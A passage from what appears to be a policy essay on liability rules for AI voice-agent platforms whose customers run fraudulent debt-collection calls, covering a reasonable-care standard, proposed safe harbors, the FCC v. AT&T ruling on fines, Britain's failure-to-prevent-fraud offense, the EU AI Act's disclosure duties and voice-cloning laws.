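A platform with a duty of reasonable care would be liable for fraud that it should have discovered, even if it suspected nothing. A court order published by the U.S. Department of Justice (2022) applies such a standard to a phone provider, barring it from assisting callers that it knows, "or should know", are making certain illegal calls. The order binds only the defendants and people acting with them, but lawmakers could apply the same standard to every platform.

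Judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula under which a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent. In the earlier example of a million calls, ten fraudulent accounts made 100 calls each, and software could flag each account after about 11. Closing the accounts then would prevent about 890 calls and, at an average loss of $1 per call, $890 in losses. At the per-call cost of Anthropic's Clio, the analysis would cost about $488. The margin is small once staff have to review the accounts, but the $1 leaves out the annoyance of a scam call, for which the TCPA sets damages at $500. If that amount is counted, monitoring is easily worthwhile.

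Under this standard, platforms no longer benefit from not knowing about their customers' fraud, but honest platforms are left unsure how much they have to do. A jury that has just heard from a victim may think almost any missed signal was obvious. Telnyx has made a similar complaint about the FCC's rule. An anxious platform might refuse all debt collectors, including lawful ones.

#### A safe harbor

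A safe harbor for companies that meet a stated standard, like the one INCOMPAS wants for customer checks, could provide that certainty. In its 2026 proposal, the FCC asked whether to create one, and whether it should also protect companies that use effective AI or other automated systems to identify bad customers. It separately raised the possibility of independent audits and a formal certification that a company knows its customers.

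This would not solve the knowledge problem for agent platforms, because it would protect only originating providers, which most platforms are not, and only from the FCC. People who received the calls could still sue under the TCPA, and the FTC could still bring a case. Only Congress could create a safe harbor for monitoring that also blocked those claims.

Such a law could protect a platform from liability based on its own alarms if it acted on them within a day. In the example, this would cut the fast platform's expected liability from $25,000 to almost nothing, while an unmonitored campaign would still cost $50,000. The danger is that a platform would install a poor detector that rarely raised an alarm. An independent auditor could test for this by opening accounts that imitate known scams and seeing how long they last. Combining the safe harbor with a duty of reasonable care would work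 better than either alone, because the duty would penalize platforms that didn't monitor, and those that did would know from the safe harbor when they had done enough.

### What *FCC v. AT&T* decided about fines

The FCC also needs a court to force a company to pay a fine. On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the agency's system of fines 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T*, but only because the fines are not binding until a court enforces them.

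The case began with fines totaling about $196 million against AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint over their handling of customers' location data. The carriers argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial, relying on *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a 2024 decision in which the Court stopped the Securities and Exchange Commission from imposing fraud penalties in its own proceedings. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the SEC could collect those penalties directly, for example by taking money from a person's wages, but the FCC has no power to collect its fines directly.

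A company that receives an FCC fine can pay it and appeal to a court that has no jury and largely defers to the FCC's findings of fact. Or it can refuse to pay and wait for the Justice Department, which has five years to sue. If the department sues, the government has to prove its case again, on the facts and the law, and the company can ask for a jury. In the meantime, the fine accrues no interest, and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid fine against the company in other proceedings.

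The Congressional Research Service expects more companies may now refuse to pay FCC penalties. The Justice Department might decide a case is not worth its time, so a proposed penalty of $2,500 per call is less certain than it looks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* nevertheless describes the decision as a victory for the FCC, because a long investigation and a public finding of fault can still push a company to settle.

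That pressure works on a phone company with investors and large customers, but it works poorly on one that expects to close within a year. The threat of removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database is probably more effective against such a company.

### British, European and voice-cloning laws

Under Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organization commits an offense if an "associated person", such as an employee or agent, commits fraud intending to benefit the organization or its clients. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the organization's managers knew about the fraud. The organization has a defense if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offense took effect in September 2025 and carries an unlimited fine.

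The defense rewards companies that look for fraud, so the law largely avoids the knowledge problem. But it probably would not cover the platform in the debt-collection case, because an associated person performs services for the organization, while the fake collector buys services from the platform and steals for its own benefit. The law also covers only organizations that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover, and more than £18 million in assets. Many voice start-ups would be too small. Lawmakers who wanted to copy the British approach would have to extend it to fraud by customers and choose a threshold based on the number of calls.

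The European Union's AI Act regulates disclosure instead. Since August 2026, companies that provide AI systems meant to talk to people have had to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic audio so that software can detect it, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time. Businesses that use deepfakes must disclose them. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for most companies the higher of the two applies.

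If the fake collector called people in Europe, the platform could be liable for failing to build in a disclosure that the caller is AI, even if it knew nothing about the fraud. This would give the platform a reason to stop customers from removing the disclosure. But lawful debt collectors use voice agents too, so a person who learns that the caller is software still doesn't know whether the debt is real.

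American laws on voice cloning mostly protect the person whose voice is copied. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, can make a company liable for supplying a tool whose primary purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would similarly target products designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas. Under either, a plaintiff would not have to prove what the supplier knew about each customer, but a general voice platform could argue that its main purpose is lawful. Neither would help the people the fake collector called, because the collector used a stock voice, not a cloned one.
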